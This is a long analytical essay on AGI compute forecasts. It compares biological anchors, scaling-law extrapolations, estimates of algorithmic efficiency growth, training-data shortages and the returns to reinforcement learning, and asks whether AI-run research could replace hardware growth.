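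Excess error also measures how quickly a model gives itself away. For a run of 5e26 FLOP, the formula gives an excess of about 0.085 per token. An ideal judge, who knew exactly how humans and the model each choose words, would on average raise the odds that a machine wrote the text by about 9% with every token. After 35 tokens, the odds would reach 20 to 1. A human judge picks up far less, so the method includes a factor, *s*, for how many times more text a person needs:

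passage length = *s* × ln(odds required) / excess error

Suppose a person needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge. The 5e26 model would then pass as human for about 1,800 tokens, or a few pages. Passing for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper, would take about 80,000 times as much compute. Both estimates assume 2022 methods. The inputs are only illustrative, and the results are extremely sensitive to them. Because the exponent is small, each tenfold increase in passage length multiplies the required compute by more than three million. Increasing compute another 1,600-fold would make the passage only about three times as long, whatever the judge's skill.

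The result is meant as an upper bound because passing as human is harder than being useful. If nobody can tell a model's research papers from a scientist's, they should be about as good. But a model could do excellent science in a style that any reader would recognize as a machine's, and it would need less compute than the formula gives.

This may not be an upper bound, because published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and dead ends behind them. A model could therefore learn to write convincing papers without learning to do the research. A careful reader might also miss a subtle error that invalidates the result. The law's constants come from training runs at least 10,000 times smaller than Grok 4's, so applying them to runs far larger than Grok 4's is a very long extrapolation. The law also covers only text prediction, while developers now get much of their progress from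 reinforcement learning.

### Counting past jumps

Aschenbrenner argues that one more jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could lead to AGI. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, so another such jump could produce a model as capable as an AI researcher.

His numbers lead to 4 to 40 times Grok 4's compute, not 1,600 times. He considered hardware growth of 100x to 1,000x over GPT-4 likely or plausible, which would raise GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP to between 2e27 and 2e28. Todd's 1,000x over GPT-4 also ends at 40 times Grok 4. Even the full 10,000x increase in physical compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, if repeated, would reach 2e29 FLOP, or 400 times Grok 4. A forecaster can get a larger requirement only by counting from Grok 4, which assumes that the 25-fold increase since GPT-4 brought AGI no closer.

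The argument also assumes that multiplying compute by a given factor always brings the same amount of progress toward AGI. The Chinchilla formula partly supports this, because each tenfold increase removes the same percentage of the excess error, but the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. Going from GPT-2's compute to GPT-4's would cut excess error from about 0.57 to 0.14, and another 10,000x increase would cut it from 0.14 to 0.03, a reduction about a quarter as large. The last few hundredths may matter most, since the hardest reasoning in a text affects only a few of its words, but the formula doesn't show whether they do.

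In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, estimate that effective compute grows about 10x a year and could reach 1,000 times its present level by the end of the decade. Abilities will grow exponentially if they keep pace with effective compute, but only steadily if each new ability takes exponentially more compute than the last. The researchers say nobody can definitively tell which will happen, though they see faster progress on many tests in recent years as a sign that abilities have lately grown faster than linearly over time.

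OpenAI's later models weaken the link between increases in training compute and gains in capability. GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases, and *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that it used no more than about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. The essay attributes much of the recent speed-up in AI progress to letting models reason longer when they answer. If a new way of using compute can replace most of a hundredfold increase in training compute, past increases are a poor guide to how much the next jump in capability will need.

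Even if equal ratios of compute did bring equal steps in capability, forecasters would still have to estimate how many steps remain. If AGI is two GPT-2-to-GPT-4 steps beyond GPT-4 rather than one, the requirement rises from 2e29 to 2e33 FLOP. Counting the distance from high-schooler to researcher as one step relies on the stages of human schooling, but models don't develop as evenly as children do. GPT-4 knew more facts than any high-schooler and made mistakes that few preschoolers would.

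### Counting missing abilities

In 2025, Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, drew a much less optimistic conclusion from the same history. He argued that each major new ability has required several orders of magnitude more compute, that AI still lacks several of the abilities needed to replace human workers, and that only a few more orders of magnitude are affordable before growth slows.

A rough calculation shows why this delays AGI. If each major ability takes 1,000 times more compute, slightly less than the five-year increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4, then AGI needs about 1,000 times Grok 4's compute if only one ability is missing. If two are missing and must arrive one after the other, it needs a million times. Epoch AI considered 2e29 FLOP feasible by 2030, which is about 400 times Grok 4's compute and not quite enough for one ability.

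The count of missing abilities is unreliable because there is no agreed list, and "long-term planning" could be one ability or five. A single increase in compute can also improve several abilities at once, as it did with translation, summarizing and programming.

The strongest reply is that reasoning, the most recent major ability, didn't require several orders of magnitude more total training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoned far better than GPT-4.5 and probably took less compute to train. If the missing abilities also depend mainly on finding the right method, counting orders of magnitude overestimates how much compute they need.

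Erdil's side answers that reinforcement learning started from such a small share of training compute that developers could increase it a hundredfold while no more than doubling the total. By that accounting, reasoning did require about two orders of magnitude more compute, but only within reinforcement learning, which had used very little. A commenter on the *Contra Alexander* essay makes a similar point and adds that the gains from reinforcement learning were narrower than they looked. Another ability of this kind would require a hundredfold increase in total training compute unless researchers find some other neglected use of compute.

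### Starting from what current systems can do

Another method is to estimate what share of human work AI can already do and how much more compute AI would need to do the rest. Tom Davidson built such a model in 2023, extending Cotra's work to include the effects of AI speeding up its own development. John Crox re-ran it with newer data in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

Davidson's central estimate is that AI needs 100 times as much effective compute to go from doing 1% of tasks to doing 20%, and another 10,000 times as much to reach 100%. Crox estimated that late-2024 systems could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute. These estimates lowered the requirement for full automation from Davidson's original 1e36 FLOP to 2e32 FLOP, or 200,000 times the late-2024 level.

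At 12x a year, effective compute would grow that much in 4.9 years, by late 2029. Grok 4 came out about half a year into that period. If it was on the trend, developers would need roughly 400 times its physical compute by the end of the period, assuming better algorithms provide the rest of the growth in effective compute.

Crox acknowledges that the 2.5% figure is hard to support with evidence. He considers anything from 1% to 10% reasonable, and starting from 1% raises the requirement only to about 5e32. The estimate depends much more on the six orders of magnitude of compute between 1% and 100%. Davidson derived that gap partly from how animals' behavior changes with brain size, so this method still relies on biology. The last few percent of tasks could also be far harder than the rest.

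Some forecasters think AGI needs little more compute growth because AI systems will soon take over the work of improving themselves. In Crox's central scenario, AI does half of AI research by the end of 2027. The next generation of models uses about the same physical compute with much better algorithms, and full automation follows by the end of 2028.

Forecasts like this allow for only a limited increase in compute. At 4x a year from Grok 4's release, the largest run would be about 30 times bigger by the end of 2027 and 120 times bigger by the end of 2028. From October 2026, the remaining growth to those dates is only about 5x and 22x. The usable growth is even smaller, because developers have to finish training a model before it can automate anything. Anyone who expects an automated coder by either date is therefore assuming that it needs much less than another 1,600x increase in compute.

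Genewein and colleagues describe how existing AI abilities could spread without larger training runs. They list expensive feats by AI systems, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least 4x a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But lower costs wouldn't give AI systems new abilities, and the researchers note that many tasks may still need people.

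The view that AGI is close depends on how much work remains that computers can't check, and on whether AI can speed up research before it masters that work. Forecasts based on this view have already slipped once. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared events with a well-known scenario in which AI rapidly takes over research, and considered what would follow if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace. After also allowing for slower growth in compute, the group moved the scenario's period of rapid self-improvement to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

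### The requirements side by side

The table gives each estimate as a multiple of a 5e26 FLOP run. The middle column assumes the algorithms available when the forecaster set the requirement (2020 for Cotra, 2022 for the direct approach). The right-hand column assumes that algorithms have improved 3x a year since then and will continue to do so while physical compute grows 4x a year. Its figures can therefore be compared with the 1,600x increase in physical compute. A dash means that the method starts from physical compute and has no such conversion.

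| Method | Multiple with base-year methods | Physical multiple if algorithms keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime | 20x | Already exceeded |
| Cotra, GPT-N | 6,000x | 6x |
| Cotra, short horizon | 200,000x | 40x |
| Cotra, genome | 2 million x | 150x |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 60 million x | 1,000x |
| Cotra, long horizon | 20 billion x | 26,000x |
| Cotra, evolution | 200 trillion x | 4 million x |
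| Direct approach, 10,000 tokens (illustrative) | 80,000x | 90x |
| Direct approach, 100,000 tokens (illustrative) | 270 billion x | 400,000x |
| Davidson's model, re-run by Crox | 400,000x | 400x |
| Past jump counted from GPT-4 (Aschenbrenner, Todd) | – | 4x to 40x |
| One missing ability at three orders (after Erdil) | – | 1,000x |
| Two missing abilities at three orders each | – | 1 million x |
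| Automated coder by end of 2027 or 2028 | – | At most 30x or 120x |

Only two rows come close to 1,600x. The medium-horizon anchor does if algorithms improve 3x a year, and the count of missing abilities does if exactly one is missing and adding it takes three orders of magnitude more compute. Neither condition has much evidence behind it, so no method points specifically to a repeat of the past five years' growth. Cotra's full set of anchors and the direct approach are consistent with it, but also with much smaller and much larger increases. Aschenbrenner's and Todd's arguments, Crox's update and the forecasts of an early automated coder all point to a smaller increase.

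The estimates below 1,600x are also not independent. Davidson built on Cotra's work, Crox built on Davidson's, and several of the estimates use the same Epoch AI growth rates. Sarma and colleagues report that the central AGI dates from models of this kind now fall in the 2030s, and they call for outside researchers to test the assumptions as rigorously as others test climate and economic models. The assumption that algorithms will keep improving 3x a year shrinks the numbers in the right-hand column more than any other assumption.

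## Whether better algorithms can stand in for more compute

Training compute grew about 1,600x between GPT-3 and Grok 4. If algorithmic efficiency also rose 3x a year, it grew 243x over those five years, and effective compute grew about 390,000x (1,600 × 243). "Another five years of growth" can therefore mean 1,600x more physical compute or 390,000x more effective compute. The two are equivalent only if algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

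The table shows how much physical compute would have to grow to raise effective compute by 390,000x in five years, starting from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP.

| Future efficiency gain per year | Gain over five years | Physical growth needed | Resulting training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 7.6x | 51,000x | 2.6e31 FLOP |
| 3x | 243x | 1,600x | 8e29 FLOP |
| 6x | 7,776x | 50x | 2.5e28 FLOP |
| 10x | 100,000x | 4x | 2e27 FLOP |

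The 2e29 FLOP run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would deliver the whole effective increase if algorithms improve about 4x a year. The run would be a quarter of the size needed if they improve 3x a year, and eight times the size needed if they improve 6x a year.

All four rows assume that the past rate was 3x a year. If it was 6x, effective compute grew about 12 million-fold, and repeating that growth at 6x a year would again take 1,600x more physical compute. So a forecast based on repeating past growth depends mainly on whether algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down. The rate itself matters more for a fixed target, such as one of Cotra's brain-based anchors.

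### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a result and track how much compute it takes to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019. That is a halving every 16 months, or an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the answer depends on the target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to save little, but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, in which case almost all the progress is attributed to algorithms.

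Gains of this kind also occur outside neural networks. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites Grace's earlier review of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields, in which better algorithms contributed 50 to 100% as much as better hardware. Grace considered those figures optimistic, partly because fields with fast progress attract more attention.

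The usual figure of 3x a year for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced its *N* (parameters) and *D* (training tokens) with "effective" quantities that grow each year:

effective *N* = *N* × e^(*a*(*Y* − *Y₀*))

effective *D* = *D* × e^(*b*(*Y* − *Y₀*))

*Y* is the year a model came out and *Y₀* is a reference year. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(*a*+*b*) each year. Fitting the formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 gave an annual factor of about three.

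The method falsely assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

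A newer estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that each model's score, *C*, depends on its training compute, *F*, as follows:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how strongly the score responds to compute, and *b* is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the methods are the same, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise through compute alone would have required multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

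The value of *k* comes from only 12 models, and the estimates differ across the three generations. The first Llama implies efficiency growth of 5x a year, Llama 2 implies 4x and Llama 3.1 implies 20x. Including statistical error, the estimates run from 1x to 50x a year. That range covers every row of the table above, from needing 51,000x more physical compute to needing almost none.

Other figures are less consistent than they look. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months. Epoch AI's figure measures the cost of training a model, 4x a year is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 3x a year is derived from falling prices and measures the cost of running a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, gives 2x to 6x a year.

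None of these estimates fully accounts for post-training. When Ho includes it, his best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. But his comparison of GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models trained with about the same compute, implies only 2x to 5x a year, based on the difference in their scores on a broad knowledge test.

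### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The highest estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, covers models released from 2023 to 2025. For each score on an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The required compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

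The lines for individual scores range from 2x to 30,000x a year, so neither summary figure is precise. MIRI's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. A comparison of two of Alibaba's Qwen models supports a high rate. The newer model came out seven and a half months after the older one, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher.

A commenter objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute relative to their capabilities. Removing both lowered the average to 44x but left the median at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other objections still apply. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and newer models often reason for longer before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

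Catching up is easier because the follower knows that the result is possible and often knows how the leader got there. It can also use the leader's model to generate training data or to teach a smaller model directly, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, and took 3% of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

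The developer of the first AGI will have no existing AGI to distill. It could train a very large model and distill that into a cheaper one, but it would still have to pay to train the large one. A catch-up rate of 60x a year is therefore better evidence of how soon other companies could afford AGI after the first one exists than of how much compute the first one needs.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure at the frontier because nobody tests how well old methods would have worked with today's compute. It is not necessarily slower there. If extra compute does little for the best models, an older algorithm could need a huge amount more to match a better one, and the better algorithm would then count as a very large efficiency gain.

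| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7x | – |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores of leading models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x–50x |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16x–60x | 2x–200x |

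### Gains that only appear at scale

These estimates treat compute and algorithms as separate sources of progress, so a developer short of one could make up for it with the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the two are linked. The researchers tried to identify the inventions responsible for the 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 study.

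"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments started with small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and removed one improvement at a time. Most improvements reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

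The researchers then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Most of the smaller improvements showed no such pattern, and a Transformer without them lagged by roughly the same factor at every size.

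When the results are extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, the researchers' figure for a notable model of 2023, the switch to Transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data reduces it by another 3.7x, and all other improvements by 2.6x. The combined reduction is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

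A hypothetical example shows how this can make compute growth look like algorithmic progress. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 1e24 FLOP and 100 times as efficient in a run of 1e27 FLOP. A developer that uses the new method for both runs raises its physical compute 1,000-fold between them, but its effective compute, measured against the old method, rises 10,000-fold. The extra factor of ten looks like better algorithms, but it comes from running the same method at a larger scale, and a developer limited to 1e24 FLOP would not have gained it.

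The measured rate also depends on which model researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that each activate only part of their network for any given token. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but shows no yearly gain relative to an ordinary Transformer because it is always twice as efficient.

This weakens the case for replacing compute with algorithms. In the first table, algorithms that improve 6x a year reduce the physical growth needed from 1,600x to 50x. But if part of that 6x comes from running larger models, limiting physical growth to 50x would also lower the 6x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Gundlach's team for rates of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, which compound to 7.6x and 98x over five years. A company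 that stopped scaling today would lose only the gains that come from growing further. It would not necessarily drop to the lower rate, because it would keep the advantages of its current scale and could still discover new methods.

There is little evidence for this at the scales that matter. The LSTM comparison extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and the study leaves out post-training and techniques invented after 2023. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain that improvement, but better data could.

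### Why experiments need chips

Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and most of the rest went to experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is experimental compute, then

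rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* measures how strongly progress responds to more experiments, and a larger *β* means new ideas get harder to find faster. Over time, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x, so effective compute grows 12x. If compute growth slows to 2x a year, half the old rate on a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress slows by the same proportion to 1.7x, and effective compute grows only 3.5x. If algorithms had kept improving at 3x, effective compute would have grown 6x.

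The team applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, it would be 2033 instead of 2029 before an AI system could complete, with a 50% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled human one month. But the model assumes that researchers' labor, human or AI, never limits progress, so it rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

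### AI systems doing the research

AI companies report that their models already speed up research. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these claims from 2026:

- Anthropic staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.
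- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

The companies measured all of this themselves, and none of it directly shows how much faster algorithms improved. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures inputs rather than results, and it shows that AI-run research also needs chips. In a survey by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported smaller productivity gains of 1.4x to 2x. An earlier METR study found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced software developers down.

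Cunningham's team asks whether the feedback could sustain itself: better models find better algorithms, which produce better models, and progress keeps speeding up with no growth in chips or human staff. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

return to research × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The team takes both as 3x a year, so the return is one. Capability points come from Epoch AI's index of test results, on which a 2.7-fold increase in efficiency is worth about 6.5 points. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about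 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has quadrupled since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9%. The researchers think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so this average may understate the current gain.

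Their conclusion depends heavily on the 3x efficiency estimate. If algorithms improve 6x a year and research inputs still grow 3x, the return to research rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9% per point, which matches the calculated value. At Ho's best guess of 10x, the threshold is about 7%, and the feedback would already be strong enough.

A second correction works in the other direction. Making researchers four times as productive doesn't quadruple research, because much of research is waiting for experiments. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and it uses an input's share of spending as a measure of its importance. On that basis, research effort rose by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6x, which is only 3% per point. That is well below even the 7% threshold, so the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet. The weak point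 is the assumption that researchers and compute can partly replace each other in fixed proportions, since the one attempt the paper cites to measure this was inconclusive.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of a training run's compute, and AI reduces one's share to almost nothing. The total falls by only about half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process. These short bursts of progress are most likely where a computer can check the result quickly, as with code that runs faster on the same chips.

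The philosopher Toby Ord shows that progress can grow toward infinity in a finite time only if the length of each cycle in the loop shrinks rapidly toward zero. Cycles that include a training run of several months can't shrink that far, though improvements that don't require retraining could come faster.

Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among AI experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records.

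AI-run research could still replace a lot of hardware without a self-sustaining acceleration. For algorithms to improve 6x a year instead of 3x, research would have to go only about 1.6 times as fast, because 3^1.6 is about 6. That matches the increase in research effort calculated above from Anthropic's fourfold estimate. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, effort would rise about 1.26x and algorithms would improve about 4x a year. At roughly that rate, Epoch AI's 2e29 FLOP run would match the past five years' effective growth. Both results assume that progress is proportional to research effort. They also require AI's contribution to keep growing, because new ideas get harder to find and a one-time boost would fade.

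## Whether added compute still produces general ability

Estimates of how much compute AGI needs assume that added compute keeps producing broader ability. The main evidence for this is the scaling law, which relates a model's training compute to its error in predicting text.

### What another 1,600x would buy

If a developer divides compute between model size and training data in the best way, the Chinchilla formula reduces to:

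*L* = *E* + *k*/*C*^*γ*

*L* is the average error per token, *E* is the part of that error that no model can remove, *C* is training compute and *k* is a constant. DeepMind's original constants give an exponent *γ* of 0.154. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication based on a reconstructed part of DeepMind's data, found constants that imply 0.178, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) got the same value from 245 training runs. More flexible statistical methods fitted those runs better than the formula did but implied roughly the same relation between compute and error.

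With the replication's constants, the minimum error is 1.82, and a 1,600-fold increase in compute removes about 73% of the error above that minimum. A well-balanced run would have an error of about 1.99 with GPT-3's compute, 1.86 with Grok 4's, and 1.83 with 1,600 times Grok 4's. The increase from GPT-3's compute to Grok 4's would therefore lower the error by 0.13, and a second such increase would lower it by 0.03, leaving very little error above the minimum.

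That 0.03 does not directly measure ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relation between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls it an empirical regularity that could break down beyond the tested range. It also says OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model's technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws.

### From prediction error to abilities

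Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time almost never finishes, and one that gets 90% right finishes about one time in 200. A model that gets 99% right finishes 60% of the time. Someone who tested only the first two models would see two failures and have no reason to expect the third to work. Researchers call such apparently sudden gains emergence.

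Scoring partial progress makes some of these jumps predictable, but not all. Performance on some tasks falls as models grow, and on others it falls before it rises. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found that realistic changes to the training data, the task or the experimental setup could change the relation between prediction error and task performance, sometimes so much that the usual formula no longer fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, cites work by Lourie and colleagues in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to improve the forecasts by using richer information than compute or error alone, but still describes reliable prediction as an open challenge.

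The same review, however, reports that models trained on the same data with the same prediction error have the same level of ability, even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens. So lower error does bring more ability, at least on the tests used. But a developer can't multiply compute by 1,600 and keep the same mix of data, because there isn't enough text.

### Running out of text

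According to the rule in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), the best amount of training data grows as *C*^(*α*/(*α*+*β*)), where *C* is compute and *α* and *β* are the formula's exponents for model size and data. With the refitted values, the best amount grows roughly as the square root of compute, and 1,600x more compute calls for about 36x more tokens.

The International AI Safety Report estimates that the public internet has about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, so developers must already be using lower-quality text, other kinds of data or a looser standard of quality.

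They can also train on the same text more than once. In experiments from 2023, going through a dataset about five times worked nearly as well as having five times as much new text. Further passes helped less, and the benefit was small after about 15. This is probably because new text contains more examples of rare facts and patterns, which a model has to see several times before it learns them. The experiments used less than a trillion tokens, and very large datasets may already repeat the same ideas in different words, so going through them five times may work less well.

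Sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, save compute but make the data shortage worse. Using one parameter in eight makes training about three times as efficient as using all of them, but requires about three times as many tokens per active parameter. At one in 30, both factors are about six.

Vladimir Nesov, who also made the compute guesses for 2026, combined these ratios with an assumed stock of 200 trillion usable tokens, perhaps half of them text.

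| Training run | Active share of the model | Tokens wanted | Multiple of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3e27 FLOP (2026) | 1 in 8 | 160 trillion | 0.8x |
| 6e27 FLOP (2027) | 1 in 8 | 350 trillion | 1.75x |
| 2e28 FLOP (2028) | 1 in 30 | 900 trillion | 4.5x |
| 2.2e29 FLOP (2031) | 1 in 30 | 3,000 trillion | 15x |

Nesov assumes that the developer of the 2028 model makes up for the data shortfall in two equal parts, by making the model 2.1 times larger than would otherwise be ideal and by training on the data 2.1 times. The run uses about 15 times as much compute as the 2026 one, and greater sparsity would double that to 30 times in effective terms. He guesses that the data shortage would reduce this to about 20 times. That loss of a third is modest, and much smaller than the uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

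The shortage would be worse at the scale of a full repeat. By the same ratios, a run of 8e29 FLOP, 1,600 times Grok 4's compute, would need about 5,700 trillion tokens, or 28 times the assumed stock. The size of the shortage depends on the 200 trillion figure, for which Nesov gives no detailed count. In 2025, he assumed 100 trillion. A developer short of data could also choose a less sparse model and accept the loss of efficiency.

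### Other sources of data

The International AI Safety Report estimates that video could supply 1e15 to 1e16 tokens, 5 to 50 times Nesov's stock, and that sensors in connected devices could add 1e17 a year. But a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph, and developers don't know how to learn from video as efficiently as from text. One reason, according to Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer and prominent critic of language models, is that a language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which might have 65,000 entries, but nobody can list every image that might come next in a video. LeCun thinks people and animals predict an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every detail, but researchers have not found an efficient way to train machines to do this at scale.

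Models can also write their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check it. Computers often can't check data on strategic planning or scientific hypotheses, so errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. A second model trained to judge the answers might help, but the International AI Safety Report calls that approach largely theoretical.

Genewein and colleagues also count simulations and the experience a model gathers by acting in an environment as sources of data. More compute can produce more of this data, so they think limited data might slow progress without stopping it, although they don't rule out a serious shortage in the coming years. Their argument is strongest for skills that can be simulated or checked automatically. It gives much less reason to expect general ability, because AGI also has to do work for which no simulator or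 automatic check exists.

### Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that developers mainly scaled pre-training until 2023, then reinforcement learning from 2024. If compute grows as it did before, the increase would therefore go toward a different kind of training from the one that produced the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

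Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. They plot the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer questions (inference). A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

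A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord therefore concludes that matching the gain from 100x more inference compute requires about 10,000x more reinforcement learning compute.

The charts support a slightly smaller number than Ord's. At 33 points per 100x, a gain of 60 points takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300x. In a later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. At that rate, 60 points takes about 7,400x. Ord's figure is a round number, but both charts support his main point that the training slope is much shallower.

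He also compares whole models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. That fits his rule, since half an order of magnitude is about 3x. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests, which would also fit if OpenAI had increased reinforcement learning tenfold again. OpenAI has not said it did, so this comparison is weak support.

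The slope is shallow, but early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total. A tenfold increase from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute raises total training compute by only 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch suggested that the company was already using equal amounts for the two.

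Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match one generation of GPT through reinforcement learning alone. Two earlier studies suggest that a generation's usual 100x increase in pre-training improves a model about as much as 1,000x more inference. To convert inference to reinforcement learning, Ord doubles the orders of magnitude, which gives 1,000,000x. One of the studies used board games, so its results apply only roughly to language models.

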